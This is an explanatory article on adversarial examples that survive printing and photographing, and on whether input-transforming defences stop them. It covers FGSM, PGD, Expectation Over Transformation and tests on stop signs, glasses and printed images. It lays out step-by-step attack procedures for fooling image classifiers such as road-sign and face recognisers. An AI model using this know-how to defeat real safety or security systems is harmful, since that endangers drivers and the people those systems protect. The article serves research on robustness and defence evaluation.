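# Adversarial objects that survive the physical world, and what they mean for defences that transform the input

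## What is an adversarial example, and what lies between an attacker and a camera's classifier?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, while a person still sees what the input is. The best-known examples are images. Someone might shift the pixel values in a photograph of a turtle by amounts too small to notice, so that a program that names the objects in photographs labels it a rifle. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology report of the US standards institute NIST, describes similar attacks on speech, text, video and malware detection. Such attacks date back at least to 2004, when researchers fooled simple spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues extended them to deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where adding a barely perceptible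 pattern to images made a network misclassify them. The same pattern could also fool a second network trained on different data. Vassilev and colleagues still consider it an open problem to build models that resist such inputs and stay accurate.

That finding raised two questions. One was whether an altered object could fool a camera's classifier when the attacker never edits the digital picture and the angle, distance and light keep changing. The other was whether a defender could protect a model by cropping, compressing or denoising every picture before it is classified. Both answers depend on how much of an attack remains after the input has been transformed.

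### What the attacker changes, and by how much

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture 300 pixels wide and 300 high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 270,000. If each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), the image is a vector $x \in [0,1]^d$ with $d = 270{,}000$. Image files usually store each number in 8 bits, so it can take 256 values.

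An image classifier is a function $f$ that turns this list into probabilities, one for each category it can name. In the notation of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, $f(x)_i$ is the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $i$, and the classifier's answer is the most probable class:

$$c(x) = \arg\max_i f(x)_i$$

Many of the experiments use classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the web. Its most common version has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images, according to Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Five of the categories are kinds of turtle.

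An altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example if it is close to the original image $x$ and the classifier gets it wrong. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, sets the maximum distance. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write this limit as $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon$ for some measure of distance $\mathcal{D}$. They add that some researchers also require the model to have classified the original correctly. The definition has hardly changed since then, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also starts from a natural-looking input at a very small distance from a real one.

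Two distances dominate the literature. The $\ell_\infty$ norm (read "l-infinity") is the largest change to any single number in the list, and the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|, \qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

A common $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.031, or 8/256: every number may go up or down by eight of its 256 levels, and none by more. The two norms rank changes quite differently. If the attacker moves all 270,000 numbers by 0.031, the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 0.031 and the $\ell_2$ distance is about 16. If the attacker instead turns one number from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest alone, both distances are 1. So an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 allows a faint haze over the whole picture and forbids a single bright dot, while an $\ell_2$ budget of 2 does the opposite. (Some papers normalise the $\ell_2$ distance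 by the number of pixels, which gives much smaller figures.)

Neither norm is a good model of an attacker who can paint an object. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited", but defend it because it is precise enough for careful work and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. An attacker who works on real objects may not care whether the changes are visible. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign in shapes that resemble graffiti. The stickers are visible, but few people would find them suspicious.

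### Following the gradient

To find a harmful change among 270,000 numbers, an attacker uses the machinery that trained the model. Training relies on a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. For image $x$ with correct label $y$ a standard choice is $J(x,y) = -\log f(x)_y$. During training, software computes how the loss responds to each of the model's internal weights and adjusts the weights to bring it down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and asks how the loss responds to each number in the image. The result is the gradient with respect to the input,

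$$\nabla_x J(x,y) = \left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_d}\right)$$

This is a list with one entry for each pixel value in the image. An entry is positive if increasing that value, which brightens the pixel, raises the loss, and negative if decreasing it does. Backpropagation, the usual training algorithm, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network.

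The simplest attack built on it is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient once, throws away everything except the plus and minus signs, and moves every number in the image by the full budget in the direction of its sign:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

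In one demonstration, the network GoogLeNet classified an image of a panda as a gibbon after its pixel values were changed by the smallest step an 8-bit image can store.

Their explanation for the large effect is that the small changes add up. Suppose part of a model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size $m$ and every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. For the 300-by-300 picture and a change of one level in 255, that is more than a thousand times the average weight. Changing a single input from dark to bright shifts the sum by only about one weight. Random noise of the same size has far less effect than the chosen changes, because the increases and decreases it causes mostly cancel. In a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised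 the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, so one big step can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, compared attacks on 50,000 ImageNet images. FGSM halved the accuracy of a network called Inception v3 with the smallest budget they tried, two levels out of 255, and a larger budget then added almost nothing until it reached 32 levels. Many small steps worked better. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, goes like this:

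1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every number by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Project back. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this means resetting any number that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value to the edge of the allowed range. Numbers below 0 or above 1 go back to those limits too.
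4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops rising, then perhaps try again from another random start.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^k,y))\big)$$

Kurakin and colleagues used an earlier version of PGD that started at the original image instead of a random point. They changed each number by one level per step and took 20 steps for a budget of 16 levels. Researchers who test defences often use far more steps, from a hundred to ten thousand. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at different places with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better. These experiments do not rule out a rare point with a much higher loss that PGD misses.

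The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any $x'$ within the budget with $c(x') \neq y$ will do. A targeted attack aims for one chosen wrong answer, $c(x') = y_{\text{target}}$. The target label replaces the true one in the loss, and the plus sign becomes a minus, so that each step makes the target more probable. The distinction matters on ImageNet because an untargeted attack on the turtle may only swap one turtle species for another, which is a much less interesting error than classifying it as a rifle. Targeted attacks are harder for the attacker, so stopping them is weaker evidence for a defence than stopping untargeted attacks as well.

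### From the painted surface to the pixels

All of this assumes an attacker who can set any pixel to any value. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often don't state this assumption. It is reasonable when the attacker uploads a file to a website, but it fails when a robot, a car or a security camera takes its own pictures, because the attacker then controls only the surface of an object.

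The turtle is now a solid toy. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes the attacker's input $x'$ as a texture, the pattern of colours that covers the shell. The classifier receives $t(x')$, a picture of the toy, where $t$ stands for everything that happens between the texture and the classifier.

First, a printer can produce only some of the colours that a screen can show, and it gets those slightly wrong, by amounts that differ from one print to the next. The scene then changes what the camera sees. A lamp brightens and tints the shell, distance determines how many pixels the toy fills, and the viewing angle rotates the pattern, squeezes it and hides part of it. Eykholt and colleagues, writing about road signs, add weather and debris on the sign or the camera. They also note that digital attacks usually spread their changes over the whole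 frame, but a physical attacker can't alter the background behind a stop sign, which also changes as the car moves.

The camera also changes the image. The lens blurs and bends it, and the sensor adds noise. A very faint pattern may never register on the sensor, which limits how invisible a physical attack can be. The camera's processor then corrects colour and sharpness. A study discussed in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) showed that cameras differ enough in this processing to affect how stable an attack is. If the device saves a JPEG file, compression discards fine detail. Finally, the software crops the object and resizes the crop to the classifier's input size. If a pattern of 1,000 by 1,000 printed dots ends up as 100 by 100 pixels, each pixel blends about a hundred dots, which destroys any effect that depended on neighbouring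 dots having opposite signs. The list of obstacles has been stable for years, and *AdvScene* (2026) names viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artifacts and sensing noise as the central difficulty.

Early and recent tests differ on how much printing and photographing an image weakens an attack. Kurakin and colleagues printed ordinary digital attacks on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, roughly straight on, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a similar pipeline with six printed images and perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 levels out of 255. There the printer's distortion wiped out plain FGSM and PGD perturbations, and the classifier named the photographed images correctly. The same attacks worked again, in many cases on every image, once the attacker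 accounted for the transformation by computing the loss from the printed and photographed picture instead of the digital file. Six images are a small sample, however.

### The camera and the defender do the same kind of thing

Now suppose that the owner of the classifier wants to protect it. One popular idea is to leave the model as it is and clean up its input. The owner adds a preprocessor $g$ that crops, compresses, blurs, adds noise or denoises, and the protected system becomes

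$$\hat f(x) = f(g(x)), \qquad \text{with } g(x) \approx x$$

The condition on the right keeps the system useful, because a preprocessor that changed ordinary pictures a lot would make the model's answers on them worse too. The defender hopes that $g$ destroys the attacker's delicate pattern and leaves the turtle intact.

The expression $f(g(x))$ has the same form as the camera's $f(t(x'))$. In both cases the attacker supplies an input, something outside the attacker's control transforms it, and the classifier receives the result. Kurakin and colleagues already treated printing and photographing as a single "photo transformation", in the same category as changes of brightness or contrast. When a camera feeds a system that preprocesses its pictures, both transformations apply, giving $f(g(t(x')))$.

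A defender picks $g$ to stop attacks, whereas nobody designed daylight for that purpose. The physical process also turns a texture into a photograph, which is a different kind of thing, while $g$ turns a picture into a very similar picture, so if anything the defender's transformation is the milder of the two. But the mathematics of the attack does not depend on who chose the transformation or why. Expectation Over Transformation (EOT) tunes one perturbation for its average success over many random transformations. Researchers first used it to get past the camera, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later applied it unchanged to defences that randomise their input.

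### What the attacker knows

Whether a defence holds depends heavily on what its designers assume about the attacker. A white-box attacker knows the defence and the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can at most send queries and see answers, but that can be enough. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also build the example on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists up to four grades of attacker access, from white-box to "no-box", and calls white-box the most common setting for evaluations because it permits the strongest attacks. Eykholt and colleagues argue that someone could recover a close copy of a car's model by reverse engineering, which would make white-box attacks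 plausible in the physical world too.

For preprocessing defences, a second distinction matters more. An oblivious attacker knows $f$ but not that $g$ exists, and so runs PGD on $f(x)$. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, designs the attack after the defence is final, and targets $f(g(x))$. This may take extra work if $g$ has no usable gradient, but workarounds exist.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the oblivious case. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except an easily replaced key. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) likewise says that "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard". It adds that an adaptive attack should almost always beat an oblivious one by a wide margin, so if a paper reports about the same result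 for both, its adaptive attack was probably poor. The habit of testing against oblivious attackers has also affected how people build defences. According to *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021), developers of most preprocessing defences trained $g$ on examples aimed at the classifier alone. Training on examples aimed at both the preprocessor and the classifier gave better white-box robustness in a trial on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images.

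Kerckhoffs' principle does let the defender keep one thing secret, namely any random numbers that $g$ draws afresh for each picture, for example to decide where to crop. Even a white-box attacker then knows only which crops are possible and how likely each is, and must choose the input before the draw. Someone who leaves a painted turtle on a table is in a similar position, because they can roughly predict the range of angles and lighting but not which the next photograph will have.

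## Why were adversarial examples thought too fragile for the physical world?

By the summer of 2017, several groups had tested whether adversarial examples survive changes to the image, and in many cases they did not. Shifting a perturbed image by one pixel, cropping it or photographing it from further away often restored the correct label. The makers of the 3D-printed turtle later complained in labsix's *physical objects that fool neural nets* that some researchers had dismissed real-world adversarial examples on these grounds. But most of the tests used perturbations computed for a single fixed image, with no attempt to make them survive such changes.

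### Printed pages and printed glasses

Kurakin and colleagues, whose print-and-phone experiment gave attackers their first encouraging result, also devised a way to measure survival. For each attack and budget they used 102 ImageNet images, with clean and perturbed versions on the same sheets. Codes in the corners of each sheet let software find the page in the photograph, correct its perspective and cut out every picture at its original size. The destruction rate is then the share of successful adversarial examples that the classifier gets right again after a transformation $t$:

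$$d = \frac{\#\{k : c(x_k)=y_k,\; c(x'_k)\neq y_k,\; c(t(x'_k))=y_k\}}{\#\{k : c(x_k)=y_k,\; c(x'_k)\neq y_k\}}$$

The index $k$ runs over the test images. The denominator counts the images that the classifier named correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. A rate of 0% means every attack survived, and 100% means none did. Any wrong answer counts as survival, so the rate doesn't show whether a targeted attack still produces its target label.

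With a budget of 16 levels out of 255, printing and photographing destroyed only 12.5% of the FGSM examples, meaning they no longer fooled the classifier. The classifier correctly identified 36% of the photographed adversarial images, compared with 80% of the clean ones. With a budget of 2 levels, the destruction rate was 61%. Iterative attacks are more effective on digital images, but their examples survived printing and photographing less often. At 16 levels, the process destroyed 40% of the untargeted iterative examples and 72% of those aimed at the class the network considered least likely. With smaller budgets, the rate for the targeted attack was between 82% and 90%.

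An attacker can choose which images to print, so in a second run Kurakin and colleagues kept only images on which the digital attack had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence. At 16 levels, this selection helped FGSM (5% destroyed) and hurt the iterative attacks (60% and 87.5%). They attribute this to iterative attacks reaching high confidence through very fine adjustments among pixels, which the camera then wipes out. If so, an attack's success on the digital file is a poor predictor of its success once printed.

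The nearly straight-on view and the perspective correction made the attack easier by leaving little variation in angle and distance. But Kurakin and colleagues did not account for the camera when they computed the perturbations, and they expected attacks that did to succeed more often.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues had already tried to fool a face-recognition network with a printed object in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). An invisible perturbation spread over the whole face changed each pixel by an average of 1.7 levels, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. So they gave up on invisibility and printed boldly coloured eyeglass frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair. They computed each pattern using a set of photographs of the wearer, shifting the frames by up to three pixels and rotating them by up to four degrees at every step. When three of the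 researchers wore the glasses, the network failed to recognise them in 80% to 100% of photographs. Four of six attempts to impersonate a specific person worked at least 87% of the time, and the other two about 16%. The tests took place at a fixed distance, in a room without outside windows.

### Small transformations as a cure

Other researchers tried to use this fragility as a defence. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) cropped each image to the region containing the object and resized the crop to fit the network. They called this foveation, after the way an eye fixes on one part of a scene. Their attack used roughly the smallest perturbation that pushed the correct class out of the network's top five predictions. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the attack cut top-five accuracy from 78% to 0.5%, and cropping to the object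 restored it to 78%. On two other networks, cropping restored accuracy to about 83%.

They trace the recovery to how these networks learn. Training photographs show objects in many positions and sizes, so the network comes to recognise a dog almost anywhere in the frame. It gets no such practice with adversarial patterns. If the network behaves roughly like a linear function with weights $w$ near the image, its score for a class after a crop $T$ splits into two parts:

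$$w \cdot T(x+r) = w \cdot T(x) + w \cdot T(r)$$

where $r$ is the perturbation. The crop hardly changes the first part, which comes from the object. It shrinks the second, because the pattern no longer lines up with the weights that the attacker fitted it to.

How much cropping helps depends on the attack. The smallest successful perturbation moves an image just across the boundary between two answers, so almost anything that weakens it will undo it. When Luo and colleagues instead gave every image a perturbation of the same, barely visible size, cropping raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. They also found that an attacker can defeat the crop by computing the perturbation for the cropped image, which reduced AlexNet's accuracy to about 2%. Using a different crop restored it to 77%. This works as long as the attacker has prepared for one crop rather than the whole range.

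JPEG compression had a similar weakness, because it helped only against very small changes. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, ran FGSM against an ImageNet network called OverFeat. Changing pixel values by one level cut the average probability of the network's original answer from about 0.6 to below 0.15, and compressing the image brought it back to just over 0.4. At five or ten levels, compression made almost no difference, although an untrained eye could barely see even the ten-level change.

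Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) drew the boldest conclusion in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, writing that for reading text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". They perturbed handwritten digits with FGSM and, like Luo and colleagues, used the smallest perturbation that caused an error. A small network read 65% of the digits correctly again after the images were shifted by one pixel. It read 99% correctly after every pixel was converted to pure black or white, a common step in reading scanned documents. The 99% figure is in large part because the digits are nearly black and white to begin with, so the conversion removes little except the attack.

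Graese and colleagues also argued that a car is unlikely to be fooled by a perturbed sign, because its cameras photograph the sign many times as it approaches. If the network reads each frame correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting at least half of 30 frames wrong is about one in 28 million by the binomial formula (they put it at about one in a million). But successive frames show the same pattern from nearly the same place, so a pattern that fools the network in one frame will probably fool it in the next. If the network misread either every frame or none, the chance would be 10%.

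### Stop signs at two distances

On 12 July 2017, four researchers at the University of Illinois extended the question to road signs in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They took 180 photographs of stop signs from the passenger window of a car, at various angles and distances and in different light. They attacked two systems: YOLO, an object detector, which finds the objects in a scene and puts a labelled box around each, and a traffic-sign classifier that they had trained on German signs and 150 of their own photographs. They used 100 photographs to attack the detector, and the 30 left out of the classifier's training to attack the classifier.

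They ran three attacks: FGSM, its iterative version, and L-BFGS, a slower optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues had used. For FGSM and the iterative attack they allowed changes of up to 51 levels out of 255, far more than usual, so that nobody could blame a failure on small perturbations. They cropped the signs, printed clean and perturbed versions on A4 paper, and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to a few metres from a real one. They used YOLO to test every print, including those with perturbations made for the classifier, and counted how often it found a stop sign.

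| Perturbation made for | Attack | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | None (clean print) | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Detector | FGSM | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Detector | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | None (clean print) | 67% | 30% | – | – |
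| Classifier | FGSM | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

Lu and colleagues base their argument mainly on the detector results for the iterative attack, whose destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% as the camera moved back. They argue that a perturbation's effect depends on the scale at which the camera captures it, and that fine patterns disappear with distance.

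The numbers support this less strongly than they appear to. YOLO detected only 65 of the 100 clean prints from half a metre and 28 from a metre and a half. The percentages fit a destruction rate that counts only the signs YOLO detected when clean. If so, the rise from 32% to 86% is a rise from 21 of 65 prints to 24 of 28. The share of attacked prints that YOLO detected barely changed, from 29% to 27%. The attack more than halved the detection rate at half a metre, but had little room to lower it at a metre and a half, where YOLO missed most stop signs even without the attack.

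One attack worked better from further away. When Lu and colleagues made FGSM perturbations for the classifier, YOLO detected 47% of the attacked prints from nearby but only 7% from further away, where it still detected 30% of the clean ones. They suggest that these patterns were coarser and so easier for the camera to pick up from afar. Chance could account for some of the drop, since there were only 30 prints and YOLO detected about nine clean ones at the longer distance. But the result fits their more careful statement that a perturbation works best at a particular distance, which is different from saying that distance protects the sign. They also concede that their attack on the detector wasted effort by trying to suppress YOLO's entire output, including box coordinates, when it only needed to lower the confidence in "stop sign".

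The team then fixed printed signs over a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely mislabelled the perturbed signs. It labelled one a sports ball in two frames, which the team attributed to low resolution and ordinary error. In the laboratory, a perturbed poster about 20 centimetres from the camera was consistently labelled a toilet from one angle and a stop sign from the others. Lu and colleagues concluded that a running majority vote over recent frames could protect a car. They ended by asking, "can one construct examples that are adversarial for many or most viewing conditions?" If nobody could, they thought adversarial examples might have little practical importance.

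### A kitten, five days later

The AI company OpenAI replied on 17 July with *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), which began by confirming how brittle standard attacks are. Athalye perturbed a picture of a cat so that Inception v3 classified it as a desktop computer. When he enlarged the picture by a factor of 1.002, the network classified it as a tabby cat again. The network's input is 299 pixels wide, so the enlargement added about 0.6 pixels to the width.

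He then computed a new perturbation to fool the network across many random enlargements at once, an early use of what became Expectation Over Transformation. Later he added random rotations, shifts and noise. The new image still fooled the network under newly drawn random transformations, and it also worked when printed. The news site Quartz reported that image-recognition software mistook a printed picture of a kitten for a monitor or a desktop computer from several angles and at varying distances.

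*A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, a tutorial by the same researcher, Athalye, includes a comparison that readers can run themselves. A standard perturbation that makes a classifier label a cat "guacamole" stops working when the picture is rotated by 22.5 degrees. One computed over random rotations works from −45 to 45 degrees. The second had a budget of 8 levels and the first only 2, so the larger budget may explain some of the difference.

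Both sides agreed that minor transformations often defeat standard attacks, and Athalye and colleagues later cited Luo's and Lu's results as evidence of this. They disagreed about what followed from it. Lu and colleagues had tested three attack methods, each of which fits a perturbation to a single view, but their question was about every possible perturbation. The failure of particular methods can't show that no perturbation would work, whereas one success shows that some perturbation does, at least for the kind of model that was fooled. The success also weakens the case for a majority vote across frames, because a pattern that works from most distances fools the model in most of the frames.

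The question remained open for stop signs. The printed kitten fooled a classifier, but nobody had shown that the same approach would hide a sign from a detector like YOLO. Later experiments tested this. The kitten demonstration also had no reported success rate and did not involve a moving car. The kitten was a flat picture, so all of it stayed in view when the camera moved to one side, unlike the pattern on a solid object. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the FGSM paper, told Quartz that the Illinois perturbations "do clearly interfere" with the detector, a fair description of a fall from 65% to 29% at close range. David Forsyth, one of the Illinois researchers, said that his group had examined only whether straightforward attacks would work on self-driving cars, and that the right conclusion was "more research is needed".

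## How is a perturbation made to survive rotation, lighting and noise?

The perturbations that stopped working when someone enlarged or rotated the picture were all solutions to the same problem. The attacker looks for an image $x'$ close to the original $x$ that makes the target class as probable as possible:

$$\max_{x'} \; \log f(x')_{y_{\text{target}}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

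Angle, distance and light appear nowhere in this formula, so nothing in it favours an image that still works when they change. Expectation Over Transformation (EOT) builds them in. The attacker first chooses a distribution $T$ of transformations, such as rotations by any angle between −22.5 and 22.5 degrees, all equally likely. In the version that Athalye and colleagues give, the problem then becomes

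$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log f(t(x'))_{y_{\text{target}}}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big] < \epsilon$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over transformations $t$ drawn at random from $T$, and $d$ is a measure of distance. There is still only one $x'$, and it has to do well on average over all the views that $T$ can produce.

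Averaging the logarithm of the target class's probability, instead of the probability itself, heavily penalises views in which that probability is low. The loss is 0.69 for a view in which the target class gets a probability of 50%, and 6.9 for one in which it gets 0.1%. The average loss $L$ also gives a lower bound on adversariality, the share of sampled views in which the model outputs the target class. No view has a negative loss, so by Markov's inequality the target's probability can fall below one half in at most a fraction $L/0.69$ of the views. If the attacker reduces $L$ to 0.05, adversariality is at least 92%.

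### Measuring the change after the transformation

EOT also changes how the attacker measures the perturbation. Instead of comparing $x'$ with $x$ directly, the attacker applies the same transformation to both, compares the results, and averages over $T$. For a flat picture, Athalye and colleagues use transformations of the form $t(x) = Ax + b$, where the matrix $A$ rotates, resizes and shifts the image and $b$ adds brightness and noise. Subtracting gives

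$$t(x') - t(x) = A(x'-x)$$

so brightness and noise cancel, at least when $d$ is ordinary distance between pixel values, and only the geometry affects the size of the change. For a solid object the difference matters more, because a mark on a part that the camera rarely sees adds little to the average.

For $d$, they chose distance in LAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness and two for colour. Equal distances in LAB look like roughly equal differences to a person, which isn't true of distances between red, green and blue values.

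This constraint would make the projection step of PGD awkward, since there is no simple way to reset an image to the nearest one whose average LAB distance is below $\epsilon$. Athalye and colleagues therefore used a Lagrangian form, which turns the limit into a penalty:

$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[-\log f(t(x'))_{y_{\text{target}}} + \lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

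The number $\lambda$ controls how heavily visible change is penalised. A high value keeps $x'$ close to the original but may leave the attack too weak, while a low value allows a stronger attack with more visible changes. The attacker no longer sets the size of the perturbation directly, and may have to try several values of $\lambda$ to get an acceptable size.

### The loop

Nobody can compute the average over infinitely many rotations exactly. But $T$ does not depend on $x'$, so the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, and the attacker can estimate that from a handful of samples:

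$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log f(t(x'))_{y_{\text{target}}}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_{x'} \log f(t(x'))_{y_{\text{target}}}\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x'} \log f(t_i(x'))_{y_{\text{target}}}$$

The whole procedure is then a small change to an ordinary gradient attack:

1. Start with $x' = x$.
2. Draw $n$ transformations $t_1, \dots, t_n$ from $T$.
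3. Apply each of them to $x'$ and to $x$, and run the classifier on every $t_i(x')$.
4. Average the $n$ losses, including the penalty for visible change.
5. Backpropagate through the classifier and through each transformation, to find how the average loss responds to each number in $x'$.
6. Move $x'$ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and reset any number below 0 or above 1 to that limit.
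7. Go back to step 2 with new draws, until the loss stops falling.
8. Test $x'$ on transformations that played no part in the optimisation.

Step 5 requires transformations with usable derivatives. Rotating, resizing and brightening have them because each output pixel is a smooth function of a few input pixels.

Athalye's tutorial uses a simpler variant that keeps the $\ell_\infty$ budget and brings $x'$ back within it after every step. It draws 10 rotations per step for 300 steps, or 3,000 passes through the network, compared with 100 for the single-view attack on the same cat. The single-view loss falls at every printed checkpoint, but the EOT loss falls to 0.0035 at step 200, rises to 0.0066 at step 250 and ends at 0.0023, because each figure is an average over ten new angles. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, a 2022 paper that treats such attacks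 as stochastic optimisation, links less noisy gradient estimates to faster progress. The noise falls only with the square root of the number of samples per step, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

EOT's repeated sampling takes time. In *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021) ran EOT on 1,000 images with 50 samples at each of 50 steps. This took 56,580 seconds on one graphics card, almost 16 hours in total or just under a minute per image. That delay matters little to someone painting a single object, but it is a nuisance for a researcher testing thousands of images.

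The method has hardly changed since. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a software library that includes a wrapper for EOT, which averages a classifier's predictions and gradients over a set number of random transformations. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) averages gradients over random rotations, sizes and brightness levels to design patches for traffic signs. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) does the same with random resizing and cropping, so that a perturbation doesn't depend on exactly how the target system prepares its images.

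### Why new draws at every step?

An attacker could instead pick a few transformations once and optimise over those. In an early version of their paper, Athalye and colleagues compared this approach with EOT on one picture of a cat, with "oil filter" as the target and a budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255. The attack was meant to work at every zoom level from 1 to 5. Plain PGD worked only at 1. PGD over the fixed zoom levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 worked at those levels but not at other points in the range. EOT, with zoom levels drawn at random from the whole range, worked throughout. This was only one image, and five levels make a coarse grid, but the failures between levels show that a perturbation can work at the views it was optimised for and still fail at nearby ones.

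The same worry applies to attacks that optimise over a fixed set of photographs. Sharif and colleagues did this for their printed glasses, using portraits taken from the front, and Eykholt and colleagues did it for road signs. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), an early version of the Eykholt paper, calls the method Robust Physical Perturbations. Real photographs capture the effects of the light and the camera, so the attacker doesn't have to model them. But someone has to take and prepare a large number of photographs for every new object. The approach also has no clear extension to solid objects, according to Athalye and colleagues. An attacker can work out where each printed dot on a flat sign will appear in a photograph, but doing this for a curved shell requires a model of its shape. EOT can include that model by treating rendering as part of the transformation.

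EOT also differs from a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools a model when added to almost any image. In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) express both attacks with one formula, a weighted sum of losses over several "domains". For a universal perturbation, the domains are different images, so one pattern has to work on a cat, a bus and a teapot, each in a single view. For EOT, they are kinds of transformation applied to the same image. In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations were not inherently robust to transformation.

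### Four pixels

To see what the averaging does to a pattern, suppose an image has four pixels and the model's score for the target class is a weighted sum of them, with weights $w = (3,-1,3,-1)$. The camera shifts the image by one pixel with probability one half, and the pixel that drops off one end reappears at the other. The attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$.

An attacker who ignores the camera matches the signs of $w$ by adding $\epsilon(1,-1,1,-1)$. This raises the score by $\epsilon(3+1+3+1) = 8\epsilon$ if the image stays put. If the image shifts, every increase lands where a decrease should be, and the score falls by $8\epsilon$.

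EOT averages the gradients of the two views. Without a shift, the gradient is $(3,-1,3,-1)$. With a shift, each of the attacker's pixels is multiplied by its neighbour's weight, so the gradient is $(-1,3,-1,3)$. The average is $(1,1,1,1)$, so the attacker brightens all four pixels.

| Change | Gain if not shifted | Gain if shifted | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon(1,-1,1,-1)$ | $+8\epsilon$ | $-8\epsilon$ | $0$ |
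| $\epsilon(1,1,1,1)$ | $+4\epsilon$ | $+4\epsilon$ | $+4\epsilon$ |

The robust change works in both views but produces half the gain, so an attacker who needs a gain of $8\epsilon$ has to double the budget. The pattern is also coarser, because it no longer alternates between neighbouring pixels and only changes their common brightness.

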